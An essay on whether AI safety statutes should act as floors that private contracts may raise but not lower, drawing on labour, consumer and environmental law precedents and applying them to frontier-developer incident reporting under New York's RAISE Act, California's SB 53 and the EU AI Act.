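# Legal Floors for AI Safety That Private Agreements May Raise but Not Lower

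## Floors, ceilings and safe harbours

A statutory floor is a legal minimum that the people it binds may exceed but not fall below. Under a minimum wage law, for example, an employer may pay more than the legal rate, and a worker who agrees to less can still claim that rate. Legislatures have begun to set such minimums for artificial intelligence, and some apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for instance, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, according to the trade outlet CIO Dive.

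The same developers also make safety promises to customers, governments and the public. When a promise and a statute cover the same risk but require different things, the law needs a rule for which one governs. One option is the favour principle, long established in labour law, under which agreements may strengthen a statutory safeguard but any agreement that weakens the safeguard is void. Congress could instead set a single national standard and stop the states from adding to it. A statute could shield companies that follow an approved code. Regulators could hold companies to whatever they have promised. Or a legislature that objects to private companies in effect making public policy could cancel private limits that go further than the law does.

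### Contracts, codes and published promises

A contract has the clearest legal force of the private instruments available. A bank that buys access to a model can use the purchase agreement to require the developer to tell it about serious failures, and can sue if the developer doesn't. The bank gets only the rights it negotiated, and people outside the contract usually can't enforce it.

An industry code is a set of practices that several companies adopt together, sometimes at a government's prompting. For frontier AI, the nearest examples are the commitments that the White House collected from companies in July 2023 and the ones that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. A code has no legal force of its own, but it gains some when a contract incorporates it or when a statute or regulator accepts it as a way of complying with the law.

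Companies also make promises individually, the most important of which is the frontier AI framework, a published document on how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk from its models. The evaluation group METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first appeared in September 2023. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) harshly criticises both these frameworks and the joint pledges, arguing that the laboratories define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition, and revise the text when they like.

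That describes the pledges fairly but understates what the law can do with them. The US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that this power covers the 2023 commitments. The Commission judges a statement by the net impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording gives a company limited protection. It has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on this basis, but most settled, so courts have tested the theory less than that number suggests. New York and California (in SB 53) have also passed laws that require large frontier developers to publish a framework, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, though the companies still decide much of its content.

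### One deadline under four designs

Suppose a statute requires a developer to report serious AI incidents to its business customers within 72 hours. The figure comes from New York, where the report goes to the state; California's law allows 15 days, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts. The developer's contract with a bank promises a report within 24 hours, and its contract with a software company allows ten days. How long the developer has in each case depends on whether the statute's 72 hours is a floor, a ceiling or a safe harbour.

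It might be a default rule, which applies when the parties have said nothing and which they may change in either direction. Both contracts then mean what they say: 24 hours for the bank, ten days for the software company. Much of contract law works like this. (A default would make little sense for New York's actual duty, since no customer can sign away a report that a company owes to the public.)

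If the 72 hours is a floor, the bank keeps its 24 hours and the software company gets 72, whatever it signed. Zamir and Ayres (2020), in *A Theory of Mandatory Rules*, call such rules "unidirectional" because the parties may depart from them in favour of one side only. Their example is the US Family and Medical Leave Act, under which an employer must still honour a collective agreement that grants more leave than the Act does. European lawyers call this the "unilateral force" of a statutory provision. *Mandatory Contract Law* (2010) finds it in a proposed EU directive on consumer rights, which bound the business but not the consumer and provided that "consumers may not waive the rights conferred on them". Such a provision is a non-waiver clause, and it makes the weaker agreement void.

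The one-way rule fits in a line: the stricter of statute and agreement applies. For a deadline, stricter means shorter, so

binding deadline = min(statutory deadline, contractual deadline).

The deadline is min(72, 24) = 24 hours with the bank and min(72, 240) = 72 hours with the software company. For a safeguard where more is stricter, such as the number of outside tests before release, the formula takes the larger figure instead. Comparing deadlines is this simple only because hours lie on a single scale. A clause that shortened the deadline but also narrowed the list of incidents to report would be harder to classify as stricter or weaker than the law.

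A ceiling is a legal maximum. Its usual target is another rule-maker, most often a state, but a legislature can aim one at contracts as well. Limits on how long an employer may bar a departing worker from joining a competitor are ceilings of this kind. Suppose the statute requires a report within 72 hours and also forbids anyone to demand one sooner. The bank's clause falls, the software company's clause falls too, and every customer in the market gets 72 hours. (A ceiling with no minimum beneath it would strike out the bank's clause and leave the ten days alone, but the statute in the example sets a duty as well as a limit.)

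Zamir and Ayres give some reasons why lawmakers who are not hostile to protection might still forbid a more protective term. Customers who cannot judge a contract on twenty dimensions may choose better if the law fixes some of them. One event can also affect many contracts at once. Standard fire-insurance policies were introduced partly because a single fire could involve several owners, policies and insurers, and an AI failure that hits hundreds of customers on the same afternoon is somewhat similar. Rules can also set a range. In Zamir and Ayres's example, the US commercial code lets parties to a sale agree on a time limit for lawsuits of one to four years.

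A safe harbour differs from all of these because it is attached to another duty, usually a vaguer one. If the statute told developers to report "promptly" and added that any report within 72 hours counts as prompt, a developer that met the 72-hour limit would be safe. One that reported later would not necessarily have broken the law, but it would have to show that its report was still prompt. Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, gives an example from hiring in Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025). An American employer that checks a new worker against the federal E-Verify database faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to be ineligible. An employer may also rely on other proof, such as a green card, to hire someone the database does not list.

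| If the 72 hours is a… | Bank's contract (24 hours) | Software company's contract (ten days) |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 24 hours | Ten days |
| Floor, with a one-way rule | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Fixed duty with a ceiling on contracts | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Safe harbour for a duty to report "promptly" | 24 hours under the contract; 72 hours satisfies the statute | No fixed answer: after 72 hours the developer must show that it was prompt |

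Real statutes are often less clear-cut than the table. Zamir and Ayres point out that many default rules are hard to escape in practice and that many mandatory rules include ways to opt out. A Connecticut statute, for example, lets a landlord pass some repair duties to a tenant, but only in writing, in good faith and under further conditions. Safe harbours in particular tend to become limits in practice. Morse describes a 2004 notice in which the Texas education agency told school districts that their special-education numbers would not raise an audit flag if they stayed at or below 8.5% of students. Over the following decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The notice did not prohibit a higher figure, but administrators who wanted to avoid an audit treated 8.5% as a maximum until the agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

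New York's statute has something close to a safe harbour for incident reporting. Davis Polk reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may approve federal laws or guidance as alternative reporting standards.

### Limits on states and limits on contracts

Debates about AI law tend to confuse whether a state may go beyond federal law with whether a private party may go beyond state or federal law.

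The first is a question about preemption, the displacement of state or local law by a higher level of government. Federal law can set either a floor or a ceiling. The Clean Water Act sets a floor by displacing state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and allowing stricter ones, as the public-health law group ChangeLab Solutions explains. The federal meat-inspection statute sets a ceiling by barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. In 2012 the Supreme Court used that phrase to strike down California rules for slaughterhouses, even though, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) records, slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules.

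Congress often adds a savings clause, a provision stating that the statute leaves other rules in force. Its effect depends heavily on its wording, and it does not guarantee that those rules will survive. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a car-safety case, the Supreme Court held that federal regulation displaced injury claims under state law even though the statute contained a clause preserving liability at common law (law that judges develop case by case).

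The leading authority on how this applies to contracts is *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995), a U.S. Supreme Court case about air miles. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it forbade the states to enact or enforce any law relating to airline rates, routes or services. Ten years later, American Airlines changed its frequent-flyer programme. It limited the seats that members could claim and blocked out certain dates, and it applied these changes to miles already earned. Members sued for breach of contract and violation of an Illinois consumer-fraud statute.

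The Court threw out the fraud claim and let the contract claim go ahead. The fraud claim rested on an Illinois statute that set the state's own policy on how companies should behave, which Congress had ruled out. A court that enforces the airline's "own, self-imposed" undertaking does not impose any state policy. The Court had reasoned the same way in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). Federal law limited what states could require of tobacco advertising, but a company was still liable for breaking an express warranty it had chosen to give.

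Justices O'Connor and Thomas objected that contract law is state law too, and that a private term on fares has no legal effect until a state's law enforces it. Their logic seems to me hard to dismiss, but the objection lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023) describes a later case, *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), in which a traveller whom the airline had expelled from its programme relied on a duty of good faith that Minnesota law reads into contracts. The Court unanimously held that federal law preempted the claim, in part because Minnesota did not let parties opt out of the duty, which meant that the state had imposed it.

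CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US government wants a federal framework that can preempt state AI laws. If Congress borrowed the airline wording, a state's 72-hour floor would be preempted. Under *Wolens*, the bank could still enforce its 24-hour term because the developer had agreed to it. The software company would be back to ten days unless the federal statute set a minimum. The non-waiver clause that had protected it is the kind of term that failed in *Ginsberg*. A ceiling on state law therefore need not limit contracts, but it can remove the floor under them. Congress could also write a statute that reached contracts directly, and *Wolens* would not settle how courts should read it, because that case interprets a different statute with its own purpose and savings clause.

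### Why a ceiling is not an upside-down floor

In *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), the legal scholar William Buzbee argues that the important difference between federal floors, which guard against too little regulation, and ceilings, which guard against too much, is who can still act after the federal government has chosen. A floor lets states add stricter rules and lets courts hear injury claims, which bring out evidence that an agency may never have seen. A ceiling prevents both. Buzbee therefore prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice", because one institution decides, at one time, for everyone.

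Defenders of free markets reply that a ceiling is attractive because a manufacturer can plan around one known rule without worrying about what fifty states and any number of juries will do. Buzbee answers that regulators often get things wrong. Agencies work with old information and are slow to revisit decisions, and the industries they oversee can capture them. If the federal regulator errs under a ceiling, nobody else has the authority to set a better rule, and the error can last for years. Under a floor, a state that sees the problem first can act on it, and its experience gives the federal regulator a reason to reconsider.

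The argument for floors is strong where a standard may be too weak or out of date. It is weaker where the standard is too strict, because other actors can only add to a floor. A state that finds a federal minimum wasteful, for example, cannot try a lower one. Buzbee (2008), in *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity*, accepts that ceilings are sometimes appropriate.

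Buzbee wrote about governments and courts, so applying the argument to private agreements requires an extra premise. A customer that negotiates a 24-hour deadline may well know something the legislature did not, and a floor lets it act on that knowledge. But a state answers to voters for the rules it adds, while a bank and a developer answer mainly to their owners.

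## How labour, consumer and environmental law let agreements go only upward

Labour, consumer and environmental law deal with very different problems, but legislatures have used one-way rules in all three, letting private agreements raise legal protections but not lower them. Environmental law is the closest of the three to catastrophic AI risk because it mainly protects people outside the contract, while labour and consumer law mainly protect one of the parties. Labour law has developed the one-way rule in the most detail.

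### The favour principle in labour law

A German worker's terms of employment can come from a statute, a collective agreement that a trade union has negotiated, or the worker's own contract. German law ranks them in that order, as Fornasier explains in *Collective Bargaining in Germany and its Interaction with State Legislation*, so a contract cannot normally depart from a collective agreement, and neither can depart from a statute. Under the favour principle, however, the lower source prevails wherever it gives the worker more.

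Waas (2018), in *Statutes, collective agreements and contracts of employment*, gives the simplest case. If the collective agreement sets pay at 12 euros an hour and the contract sets it at 15, the worker gets 15. If the contract sets it at 10, the worker gets 12.

The German rule is in section 4 of the Collective Agreements Act of 1949. Subsection 1 gives a collective agreement direct and mandatory effect between an employer it binds and the members of the union that signed it. Subsection 3 permits a departure from the agreement only if the agreement itself allows it or the change is "in favour of the employee", according to the official translation that Ratti (2025) quotes in *Best Friend, False Friend*.

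The case of a clerk at a supplier to the aerospace industry shows how far this protects a worker. Her employer had signed two collective agreements with her union in 2015. Unusually, both let workers claim the new pay only if they also signed an individual contract adopting all the collective terms. She crossed out some other clauses in the contract she was offered and signed the rest. The employer rejected the altered version, cut her pay from 2,884 back to 2,800 euros a month and recovered the difference for the four months it had paid the higher rate.

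In its *Urteil vom 13. Mai 2020* (2020), the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, awarded her 11,830.73 euros. The judges reasoned that a collective agreement acts on the employment relationship from outside, as a statute does, and needs no further signature from a union member. The condition also forced workers to choose permanently between their old contracts and the collective terms, whereas Section 4(3) entitles them to the better of the two on each group of related terms, now and later. A worker who had signed could not have gone back to her old contract if a future collective agreement turned out worse. The union and the employer had no power to take that option away, so the court struck out the condition and left the rest of the agreements in force.

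In the same judgment, the court upheld a change that favoured the worker. The collective agreement set short deadlines for bringing claims, and the employer's lawyer waived them at an early hearing. The employer later argued that the waiver did not cover claims that arose afterwards. The court found that it did, and enforced it because the parties may drop such a deadline at any time if this helps the worker.

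France reached a similar rule in the case of Ms Chevallier, a notary's secretary who lost her job when the firm closed in 1977. Ratti recounts that a regional agreement from 1960 gave dismissed employees a special payment, while the national agreement of 1975 did not mention one. France's highest civil court upheld her claim in 1988, ruling that the more favourable source applies whatever its rank or date. The favour principle therefore also displaces lawyers' usual assumption that a newer rule replaces an older one on the same subject.

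Versions of the principle appear in Spain, Italy, Austria, Poland and much of Latin America. The Polish Labour Code states unusually clearly that a term below the statutory minimum is void and that the statutory rule replaces it. Without that replacement, a worker who had agreed to a week's notice might get the clause declared void and be left with no notice period at all. Ratti also argues that legislatures have eroded the principle in recent decades, mostly by letting company-level agreements override sectoral ones.

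The idea also applies between governments. Under article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, EU labour directives set minimum requirements, and member states may keep or adopt stricter ones. The constitution of the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, goes further by protecting private arrangements as well as national laws. Under article 19(8), a country's ratification of a labour convention does not affect "any law, award, custom or agreement" that gives workers better conditions than the convention does.

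Waas traces these rules to the weak position of a single worker facing an employer. Statutes and collective agreements exist to correct that imbalance, and a contract that could undercut them would bring it back. The same reasoning explains why some German statutes let unions, but not individual workers, agree to less than the legal minimum. The research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, says these statutes assume that unions and employers are equally strong.

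### Why a worker cannot sign the minimum away

Ratti finds no general favour principle in the United States. But the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 produces much the same result for wages and hours, through a savings clause and a line of court decisions.

The U.S. Code section *Relation to other laws* contains the savings clause. Employers who comply with federal law must still follow any state or city law that sets a higher minimum wage or a shorter maximum working week. The clause adds that nothing in the Act "shall justify any employer in reducing a wage" that already exceeds the minimum. An employer therefore cannot use the Act to justify a pay cut, but the clause does not prohibit the cut itself, so the worker must rely on the contract for anything above the minimum.

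The Fair Labor Standards Act has no non-waiver clause, but the U.S. Supreme Court supplied a rule against waiver in *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945). O'Neil had worked for two years as a night watchman in the bank's office building without overtime pay. More than two years after he left, the bank calculated the overtime it owed him and gave him a check for $423.16 in return for a release of all his rights under the Act. The Act makes an employer who underpays liable for the missing wages and an equal sum in liquidated damages. O'Neil signed the release, took the check and sued for the liquidated damages.

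The majority held that his release was void. It began from an older principle that a person cannot waive a private right granted in the public interest if the waiver would defeat the legislature's purpose. Congress had passed the Act because some workers lacked the bargaining power to secure a living wage. The Court reasoned that those workers were no better able to bargain over how much harm late payment had done them.

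The rest of the reasoning concerned deterrence and competition. The federal official in charge of the Act could not then sue for unpaid wages, so enforcement depended largely on employees' lawsuits. An employer who could buy releases cheaply from people short of money would risk little by breaking the law and settling with whoever complained. An employer also should not gain an advantage over competitors because its staff were more willing to give up their claims. These points apply to AI better than the one about bargaining power. A bank that buys access to a model has far more bargaining power than a night watchman, but a developer whose customers accept weak safeguards could still undercut one whose customers refuse them.

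Three justices dissented in O'Neil's case. They pointed out that Congress had made deliberate failure to pay the minimum wage a crime but had left liquidated damages to private lawsuits, and people may normally settle private claims as they please. An earlier version of the bill had also contained an express non-waiver clause, which a committee of both houses removed without explanation. The majority replied that the deleted clause would also have protected the minimum wage, which nobody thought a worker could waive, so its removal did not show that Congress meant to allow waiver. On the dissenters' view, however, the criminal penalties protected the basic wage without any clause. The case was closer than its later reputation suggests, and a drafter who wants the same result would be wise to include an express non-waiver clause.

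In a companion case, the dissenters agreed with the majority. A box-factory worker had accepted $500 and signed a general release, although both he and his employer knew the Act entitled him to more. The Court held the release void and allowed him to recover the remaining $276.05 in wages, plus $776.05 in liquidated damages.

The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether a worker and an employer could settle a genuine dispute about what the Act required. A year later, in *D. A. Schulte v. Gangi*, it refused to enforce a settlement of a dispute over whether the Act covered the workers. Congress relaxed the rule in 1949 by letting workers give up these claims if the employer paid the back wages in full under Labor Department supervision.

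An employer can still weaken the remedy without lowering the wage. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), employees had signed contracts requiring individual arbitration of disputes, a private alternative to court, but some wanted to bring overtime claims as a group. The Supreme Court enforced the contracts. Each employee kept the right to overtime but had to pursue it alone, which may not be worth the trouble for a small sum. A non-waiver rule that covers the duty but not the means of enforcing it can therefore lose much of its effect.

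### When labour law forbids the better deal

Waas gives Denmark and Sweden as examples of countries where an employer bound by a collective agreement may not depart from it, even in the employee's favour. The collective agreement is then both a minimum and a maximum for the individual contract, although the statute above it may still be only a minimum.

Germany does something similar with workplace agreements. Employees there can elect a works council, which makes agreements with management. Fornasier explains that a union's collective agreement overrides the council's agreement even when the council's offers workers more. The council's agreement is void even where no collective agreement applies, if unions and employers in that industry usually settle the subject between them. German law protects the union's role because unions, unlike works councils, have voluntary members, can strike,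 and have a constitutional right to bargain.

The US Supreme Court gave a practical reason for such limits in *J.I. Case v. NLRB* (1944). The employer had signed individual contracts with most of its workers and refused to bargain with their union over anything the contracts covered. The Court held that the employer could not use the contracts to avoid bargaining. It said that special advantages for individuals can damage collective bargaining as much as disadvantages, because an employer can use them to draw workers away from the union and they may come at the group's expense. The Court did not rule out all better individual terms.

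So a better term for one person can weaken the institution that secures good terms for everyone. Whether that worry applies to AI depends on whether AI has an equivalent of the union. A bank that negotiates a 24-hour deadline does not obviously weaken anyone else's protection, though it might if the developer met the deadline by taking engineers off the public report. According to Ratti, Norway departs from the usual pattern in the other direction, by letting individual workers accept less than the common standard on notice periods, wage deductions and annual holidays.

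### A ceiling for states and a floor for sellers

A consumer's position resembles a worker's, with less at stake in each deal and even less room to negotiate. The EU's Court of Justice considered this imbalance in *Océano Grupo* (2000), a case about people in Spain who had bought encyclopaedias on instalment plans. The sellers' standard contracts sent every dispute to the courts of Barcelona, where none of these buyers lived. The Court reasoned that consumers have less bargaining power and knowledge than sellers, and so accept terms they had no part in writing. It held that a judge may strike out such an unfair clause without waiting for the consumer to object, since a buyer who is unaware that the clause is unlawful would not know to do so.

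The EU's Consumer Rights Directive became law in 2011. It generally gives people who buy online 14 days to cancel without giving a reason, and up to a year longer if the trader fails to tell them about this right. Under article 25, a term that waives or restricts the right "directly or indirectly" does not bind the consumer. A shop therefore can't keep the 14 days but charge a cancellation fee, because the fee would restrict the right indirectly. Article 3(6) lets traders offer more than the directive requires, as shops with 30-day returns do.

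California's Song-Beverly Consumer Warranty Act of 1970 follows the same pattern. A buyer's waiver of its protections is "contrary to public policy", unenforceable and void, except where the Act itself allows one. Manufacturers and retailers may add express warranties of their own, but may not use them to limit the basic warranty that the goods are fit for ordinary use. A buyer can recover damages and legal fees and, if the breach was wilful, a civil penalty of up to twice the damages. However, a seller can avoid the basic warranty by selling goods "as is", if a conspicuous notice explains what that means.

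Federal law can preempt a state's non-waiver rule. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act preempted a California rule that made class-action waivers unenforceable in many consumer contracts. AT&T had charged the customers about $30 in sales tax on phones advertised as free, a sum few people would pursue on their own.

EU consumer law has set standards for member states in two ways. Under minimum harmonisation, a directive sets a floor and each state may go further. Under full harmonisation, states must adopt the same level of protection, no lower and no higher. The 1999 directive on consumer sales used minimum harmonisation. Its replacement, the 2019 Sale of Goods Directive, mostly uses full harmonisation, because legislators wanted shops to be able to sell in other member states without learning new rules.

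Article 4 of the 2019 directive bars member states from keeping or introducing "more, or less, stringent provisions" unless the directive provides otherwise. Article 21 gives sellers more freedom than states. They may offer buyers arrangements that go beyond the directive, but a term that reduces the buyer's rights does not bind the buyer.

An EU directive can limit the consumer protection a state may require while leaving sellers free to promise more, as Portugal shows. Under the 1999 directive, Portuguese law let buyers of faulty goods choose between repair, replacement, a lower price and a refund. The 2019 directive normally makes buyers accept repair or replacement first. A state may let them choose their remedy only for faults that appear within 30 days of delivery, so Portugal had to narrow its rule. A Portuguese shop can still make a binding promise of a full refund for any fault in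 the first year, but Portugal can no longer require every shop to offer one.

The ceiling has exceptions. For example, sellers are liable for faults that appear within two years, but article 10 lets states lengthen that period. The non-waiver rule covers only agreements that the buyer makes before reporting a fault. After that, the two sides may settle on terms less generous than the directive's. This answers, for consumer sales, the question that the U.S. Supreme Court left open in O'Neil's case. The compromise makes sense, because a buyer who has a broken machine knows what they would give up by settling.

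Article 17 covers sellers' and manufacturers' own guarantees. If an advertisement promises more than the guarantee document, the advertisement generally binds the company unless the company corrected it before the sale.

This design answers a worry about above-minimum safeguards under a single national standard, because a seller that promises more does not add to the rules other businesses must follow. *Wolens* drew a similar line for American airlines between obligations a state imposes and those a company takes on voluntarily. The EU legislators put the answer in the text, whereas for the airlines it came from a lawsuit.

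### Pollution and people outside the contract

A factory and its customer might both accept dirtier air, since much of the harm falls on people downwind who have no say in the transaction. Economists call such harm an externality. It justifies a legal minimum even when both companies are well advised, because a contract that suits them both can still cause asthma in a nearby town.

Section 116 of the US Clean Air Act preserves the right of states and local governments to set their own emission limits, but these may not be weaker than the federal limit where one applies. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), a power company that served the St. Louis area argued that Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide were impossible to meet at reasonable cost. The Supreme Court held that the EPA could not reject the state's plan on that ground, because Congress had left states free to demand more than industry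 could currently deliver.

Section 116 makes an exception for new cars, because another part of the Act bars most state standards for them. California can apply for permission to set its own. In 2019, when that permission was under threat, the state negotiated voluntary terms with several carmakers instead.

Article 193 of the EU treaty, roughly like section 116 in America, lets member states keep or introduce stricter environmental measures than the EU has adopted, provided they notify the European Commission and comply with the rest of the treaties. In a 2005 case, *Deponiezweckverband Eiterköpfe*, a German landfill operator objected that Germany's limits on organic waste were stricter than the EU's landfill directive required. The Court of Justice upheld the German rules and added that the extra strictness did not have to pass the EU's usual proportionality test as long as no other treaty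 provision was involved. Article 193 covers only measures that the EU adopts under its environmental powers. A state that wants to go further than a law passed to build the single market faces a much more demanding procedure.

Neither section 116 nor article 193 mentions contracts, but they hardly need to, because a customer has no authority to release a factory from a duty owed to the public. The factory can promise its customer to emit half the legal limit, but if it emits twice the limit, the contract is no defence. The US Superfund statute of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up contaminated land, makes this explicit. Under section 107(e), a landowner cannot transfer its liability by contract, but it can arrange for someone else to reimburse it. The government can still pursue the landowner, and the contract determines only who ultimately pays.

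Private agreements that demand more than environmental law does are common. In *The New Wal-Mart Effect*, the legal scholar Michael Vandenbergh (2007) examined the largest companies in eight retail and industrial sectors and found that more than half imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers. A large retailer can require a factory abroad to stop using a chemical that local law permits, and can take its orders elsewhere if the factory refuses. Vandenbergh argues that such contracts fill gaps where the exporting country regulates weakly. His count shows that the requirements are widespread, but they do not guarantee less pollution, and a buyer may not check whether its suppliers comply.

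Contracts can also reinforce the legal minimum. *The Private Life of Public Law* (Vandenbergh, 2005) describes how lenders, and companies buying other businesses, write environmental promises into their agreements. A bank that lends against a factory site may ask for an inspection that no regulator has ordered, in case the borrower owes millions for a clean-up.

Catastrophic AI risk has the same structure. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would have no contract with the developer. A bank buying the model might demand excellent protection for its own data and ignore biological misuse, without either party misjudging its own interests. This gives a legislature a reason to set a minimum even when neither party is a weak bargainer. It also limits what agreements can be expected to add above that minimum, since customers will pay for the safeguards that benefit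 them.

The Clean Air Act's rules on chemical accidents are a closer comparison than its rules on ordinary air pollution, because a regulator can measure what comes out of a chimney every day, while an AI catastrophe may never happen or may happen once. Congress added the accident rules in 1990, six years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Facilities that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances must analyse a worst-case release, run a prevention programme, plan an emergency response and file the plan with the government. Section 112(r) expressly allows states to require more. A frontier AI framework has a similar purpose, but the chemical rules prescribe much more of what the plan must contain.

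### The drafting parts

A working one-way rule needs a minimum, a non-waiver clause, a savings clause and a remedy, but legislatures have not always written down all four.

| Part | US wages | EU consumer sales | US air pollution and waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Minimum wage and overtime pay | Liability for faults that appear within two years | Federal emission limits |
| Non-waiver clause | None in the Act; the U.S. Supreme Court inferred one | Article 21(1) of the Sale of Goods Directive | Largely unnecessary, since the duty is owed to the public; section 107(e) of the Superfund statute prevents transfers of liability |
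| Savings clause | Higher state and city standards | Sellers' more generous terms, but few stricter state laws | Stricter state and local limits |
| Remedy | Unpaid wages, an equal sum on top and legal fees | Repair or replacement, then a lower price or a refund | Government penalties and lawsuits by members of the public |

Who has to notice a breach depends on who can enforce the rule. A worker knows what they were last paid and can sue if it was too little. People who live near a factory may have no contract to enforce, so section 304 of the Clean Air Act allows "any person" to sue a company that violates an emission limit, subject to notice requirements and the constitutional rules on who may bring a case. The law could rely on customers to enforce a developer's duty to report incidents to them, but it could not rely on the people protected by a duty to test for dangerous capabilities,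 because they would have no way of knowing that the developer had skipped a test.

For the 72-hour reporting duty, the non-waiver clause should specify what replaces a void deadline, as the Polish Labour Code does for void employment terms. It would also have to cover clauses that keep the deadline but bar the customer from suing over it. The savings clause needs the most care, because it can protect stricter laws, stricter agreements or both. Section 116 of the Clean Air Act covers only governments' stricter rules, Article 21(2) of the Sale of Goods Directive protects better terms that sellers offer, and the ILO constitution covers both laws and agreements. A federal AI statute with a clause modelled on section 116 would preserve New York's stricter rules, but a court would have to decide from the rest of the statute whether the bank's 24-hour deadline stands.

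## The case for a one-way rule in AI safety law

A developer and its customer can sign a contract that suits them both but leaves everyone else badly protected. Suppose a round of outside testing costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. The disaster would do $10 billion of damage, of which the two companies would bear $500 million. The testing would reduce their own expected losses by only $500,000, so they skip it, even though it would reduce total expected losses by $10 million, five times its cost.

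In general, if Δp is the amount by which a safeguard lowers the probability of the disaster, then

the parties will pay for it when cost < Δp × harm to the parties;

society gains from it when cost < Δp × harm to everyone.

The main argument for a legal minimum in AI safety is that two sensible, well-informed companies will leave out any safeguard that costs more than it saves the two of them, even when it costs less than it saves society as a whole.

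The outsiders can't bargain for the testing, because there may be millions of them and none knows in advance who the victims will be. Lawsuits could make up for this if developers expected to pay for all the harm, but a company can't lose more than it owns. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The act's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company just over that threshold could owe two years' revenue for the smallest disaster that qualifies on damage alone. If that bankrupted it, a disaster ten times as large would cost its owners nothing more.

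All this supports a legal minimum more directly than it supports a ban on waivers, since customers can't waive a duty owed to the public anyway. But a contract can still weaken that duty, for example by requiring customers to reimburse the developer's fines or by forbidding people who notice a breach from reporting it. Such terms are the best reason for a non-waiver clause.

### Hidden tests, lost deals and better safeguards

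Even a customer that cares about outsiders will struggle to tell which model is safe. The developer has seen the failed tests and near misses, while a customer such as a bank sees the price, the performance and a published report. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, so that report may be incomplete. A buyer that can't tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one has little reason to pay more for the first, so the developer can't recover the cost of the extra testing. A legal minimum gives the buyer something to rely on without inspecting the model.

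EU law addresses part of this problem by requiring contracts to include certain terms. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute. Under the amended article 25(4), a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act.

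Competition can make matters worse by pushing developers to give up safeguards they would prefer to keep. For example, a large customer in a hurry might ask two developers to skip an independent audit and give the contract to whichever agrees first. If the law voids that concession, neither can offer it, and they have to compete on something else. In an open letter of June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) opens with that letter.

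The letter is informed testimony about incentives, but it does not show how often competition has weakened a safeguard. There is also evidence on the other side, since the major developers had already published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's findings. The findings also state that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public. That is the better argument for a legal minimum, because it adds little burden for careful companies and binds the rest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a similar point about SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, saying that its risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

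A floor also leaves companies free to find better safeguards. Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, so a legislature that fixed one method for everyone would probably choose badly. Under a floor, a hospital can demand a test that no legislator has thought of, and other buyers can copy the test if it proves useful. SB 53 encourages but does not require disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". A floor leaves less freedom if the statute prescribes a particular test, because a developer that invents a better one then has to run both.

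### Where AI law already has parts of the rule

Current AI law protects stronger agreements in some places and cancels weaker ones in others, but it seldom does both together.

Article 2(11) of the European Union's AI Act leaves the EU and its member states free to keep or pass laws that are more favourable to workers where employers use AI, and to encourage or allow "the application of collective agreements which are more favourable to workers". The labour-law scholar Cristofolini concludes that the Act sets only a minimum shared framework for the workplace. But article 2(11) is only a savings clause. It does not void weaker agreements or cover a contract between a developer and a bank.

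The July 2026 amendments did not change article 2(11), but they added a related limit on the European Commission. The new article 2(13) lets the Commission relax some duties for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, but only where those laws protect people at least as well and the change "does not reduce the overall level of protection".

SB 53 prohibits certain agreements that would weaken its protections. A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into a rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that stops a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. An employee who alleges retaliation need only show that the report contributed to the developer's action against them. The developer must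 then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The ban is strong, but it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who comes across a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The ban doesn't cover outside testers or customers.

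California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government entity. A federal agency could therefore agree to terms that lower the act's minimum duties, which no private customer could do.

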